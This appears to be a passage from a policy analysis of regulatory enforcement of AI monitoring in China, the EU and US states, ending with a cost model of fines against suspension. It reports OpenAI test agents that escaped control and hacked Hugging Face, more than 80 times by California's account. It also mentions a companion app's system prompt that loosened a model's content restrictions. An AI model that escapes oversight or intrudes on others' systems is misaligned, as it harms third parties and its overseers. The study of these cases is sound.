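Merits & Tree's summary does include some evidence of monitoring work. The Zhejiang office ordered corrections that covered models' ability to review content. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking, Zhipu built a model that reviews several kinds of media, and MiniMax identified and blocked users who tried to write viruses and phishing software. The Chinese summary presents these companies, along with Huawei and DeepSeek, as examples of platforms that had done their duty. Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists all five as involved in the investigation, which could suggest instead that they were under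 suspicion.

The campaign spread the work of enforcement to companies such as Huawei, which added a special check for generative AI filings and labels to its app store. An app store can run this check on thousands of apps with little effort, but it won't reveal whether a companion app recognises users in danger.

Much of the later enforcement targeted people who used AI to make illegal content, rather than the providers of the AI. In June the CAC publicised penalties against several accounts for false military information (Jiang, 2026, *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information*). In Shanghai alone, platforms removed more than 1.74 million posts and penalised over 4,200 accounts between late June and late July, according to MLex's *China's financial hub intensifies AI cleanup, penalizes 4,200 accounts* (2026). Some of the harmful content presumably got past a provider's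 filters, but the published figures don't separate those posts from ones that an AI service produced lawfully and a user then misused.

### Missing labels

China requires visible and technical labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. In February 2026 the CAC concluded several investigations of platforms that had spread unlabelled content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* (2026).

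In April it named three apps from TikTok's owner, ByteDance: the video editor CapCut, the image and video generator Dreamina AI, and Maoxiang, an app for talking to AI characters. TechNode reported that local regulators were to respond with interviews, correction orders, warnings and stricter accountability for the staff responsible. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) confirms that the regulators also punished individuals. Neither report mentions a fine.

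Maoxiang is the most interesting of the three because it is a companion app from one of China's largest technology companies. The regulator publicly penalised it for missing labels, not for failures over dependence or users in crisis. The measures on human-like services weren't yet in force, so the case doesn't show how the CAC would handle those failures today. But a missing label is much easier to prove than dependence, because an official can take a screenshot of the app.

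### The Alien Chat case

The makers of Alien Chat, another Chinese companion app, received much heavier punishment. In September 2025 a court in Shanghai's Xuhui district convicted two of them of producing obscene material for profit. One was sentenced to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. Both appealed, and a higher court in Shanghai heard the case in January 2026.

The fault was harmful output, namely sexual conversations between users and the app's AI characters. The prosecution also relied on the developers' system prompt, which loosened the underlying model's restrictions on sexual content. The case therefore differs from one in which a provider's poor detector misses a problem. If the developers wanted these conversations, better monitoring would only have confirmed that the app was working as they intended.

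The Alien Chat case may still affect how other providers monitor their services, because a founder who might ignore a fine of 100,000 yuan will pay attention to a four-year sentence. But the sentence is for obscenity, so a companion app operator could respond by installing a very strict sexual content filter without improving the detection of suicidal users.

### The EU's information requests

In August 2026, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests asked about monitoring after release, among other subjects. The Commission didn't name the recipients. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reports that the Commission didn't send requests to some providers because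 it had already been in close dialogue with them.

These requests are the clearest example of an authority asking many companies directly about monitoring. A request doesn't imply that a company has done anything wrong, so these are not cases of failed monitoring.

The Commission's tone sharpened in September, after more reports about OpenAI's agents. According to Cornelißen, spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the incidents as the first real test of the rules. The Commission has not announced a fine or a formal finding against a model provider since then. Its powers are only four months old, and it must let a company respond before fining it, so this is not yet evidence of leniency.

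### State investigations in the United States

American states had begun to investigate OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In June 2026 Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that they ignored repeated warnings and released a product that encourages self-harm and violence while assuring users that it was safe. The same month, a group of state attorneys general opened a broad investigation into the company. New York subpoenaed information about advertising, efforts to keep users engaged, health data, and the treatment of minors and older people, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026).

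These two actions concern ChatGPT as people use it. After July, states turned to OpenAI's internal tests. In August, the coalition of 15 states wrote to the company demanding that it stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show it could run them responsibly. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced its own investigation under the state's law on deceptive trade practices.

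*Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, contains 16 requests. They include all material on how OpenAI became aware of the intrusion, a description of its safety measures, and the names of staff who had raised concerns about the safety of any model testing. The state also wants documents on every other case in which an OpenAI model entered a system without permission. If OpenAI answers honestly, investigators could learn who had noticed the warning signs in May and why the tests continued.

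California went furthest, opening a formal investigation in September and serving OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, was likely to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

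In mid-November, California sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state claims that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that it promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the state, OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

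California and OpenAI disagree about how the company discovered the breach. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its published account, OpenAI says its own alert came first, on 19 July, and that it then contacted Hugging Face. Both versions reflect poorly on the monitoring, since the agents had got into Hugging Face on 11 July. But a system that raises an alert eight days late needs a different fix from one that raises none.

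California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state says its subpoenas produced little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The court has not yet ruled on any of these claims.

The suit relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, and its caption does not cite SB 53. That choice makes sense because state officials had already said that the breach fell below SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, and the law's maximum penalty of $1 million would have little effect on OpenAI. The unfair competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, but if a court counted a misleading promise to each of a million Californians separately, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. A public nuisance claim lets the state ask for an order to remove the danger, which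 could change how OpenAI tests its models.

Because part of the case depends on what OpenAI told the public, this approach gives other developers a reason to promise little, as do the state's rules on safety frameworks. A clear legal duty to monitor would avoid that problem. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

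### How many cases concern monitoring

The table sorts the main cases by the fault that the authority relied on.

| Case | Main fault | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Three apps in Shanghai, 2025 | Missing paperwork | Penalties |
| Face-swapping app in Zhejiang, 2025 | Missing security assessment | Removal from app stores |
| Platforms in China, February 2026 | Missing AI labels | Investigations concluded |
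| CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, April 2026 | Missing AI labels | Warnings and correction orders |
| Chinese campaign, May to July 2026 | Mixed: filings, labels, data and weak content review | More than 14,000 products "dealt with" |
| Chinese campaign, from July 2026 | Harmful output, often by users | Content removed, accounts penalised |
| Alien Chat | Harmful output | Prison sentences, under appeal in January 2026 |
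| EU information requests | None established | Questions to more than 30 companies |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Harmful output and misleading assurances, as alleged | Lawsuit |
| Alabama's investigation of OpenAI | Possible failure of oversight in tests | Subpoena |
| California v. OpenAI | Failed safeguards and monitoring in tests, as alleged | Lawsuit |

None of the named Chinese cases concerns the quality of a provider's monitoring. The 14,000 products from the first phase of the 2026 campaign may include some with weak content review, which was an official target, but the CAC didn't publish a breakdown. The CAC also chooses which cases to publicise, and a local office may well have dealt with a provider's poor monitoring in a private meeting. The published record is therefore a better guide to what the CAC wants other companies to notice than to everything it does.

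The new duty to correct system deviations took effect on 15 July 2026, so there has also been little time for cases to arise. A problem such as growing dependence takes months to develop and more months to investigate.

California's case deals most directly with monitoring, but it concerns models under test. Even if the state wins, the judgment may do little to clarify how well a company must monitor a chatbot the public uses. Florida's case is about such a chatbot, and the state would have to show what OpenAI knew about its users and what it should have done. A ruling on those points could matter more to ordinary providers than anything in the Hugging Face litigation.

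### Fines against suspension

A provider has a financial reason to improve its monitoring if

*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the authority discovers the weakness and acts on it, *L* is the loss the provider would then suffer, and *C* is the cost of the improvement.

Suppose a Chinese companion app has 100,000 subscribers who pay 30 yuan a month. It earns 3 million yuan a month, or about 100,000 yuan a day. Six more people to review flagged conversations would cost 600,000 yuan a year. The largest fine under the human-like measures is 200,000 yuan, or two days' revenue, so hiring them would cost more than the fine even if the authority imposed it every year. A 30-day suspension would cost 3 million yuan, which would justify hiring them if the provider thinks the chance of suspension is above 20% a year.

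The fines deter a company such as ByteDance even less. Suspension and removal from app stores are the real threats, and the Zhejiang case shows that officials use removal against at least some AI apps. They have also used it against a very large company, the ride-hailing firm Didi. The CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi's app in 2021 and fined the company about 8 billion yuan the following year under cybersecurity and data laws.

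Large AI providers still have some reason to think they are safe from suspension. ByteDance's three apps received warnings and correction orders, and the published accounts mention no suspension. Officials may also hesitate to cut millions of users off from their AI companions. They can avoid much of that harm by stopping only new registrations, which costs a growing company a lot but lets existing users keep their companions.

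Removing an app from app stores also leaves gaps. People who have already installed it may be able to keep using it, and others can go to the provider's website. Removal works best against a new app that depends on the stores to find users.

The largest companies have more to fear from some fines in the EU and the United States. California's extra duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. A company of that size would lose at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for one violation of SB 53, but in the EU it could be fined €15 million, or roughly 3%. An EU order to withdraw a model, or a California court order to stop a kind of testing, could cost the company far more.

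The force of all these threats depends on *p*, the chance of discovery. A Chinese provider that skips its filing runs a fairly high risk, because both regulators and app stores check the register. A provider whose detector misses four out of five users in danger probably runs a very low risk of punishment until someone dies or a journalist investigates. At a 2% chance of discovery, the 30-day suspension has an expected cost of 60,000 yuan, a tenth of the cost of the six reviewers. Raising the fine tenfold, to 2 million yuan, would add only 40,000 yuan. Regular tests with planted cases would give providers a stronger incentive to hire the reviewers, because a provider that expected to fail one test every year would have to compare their cost with the full cost of a suspension.
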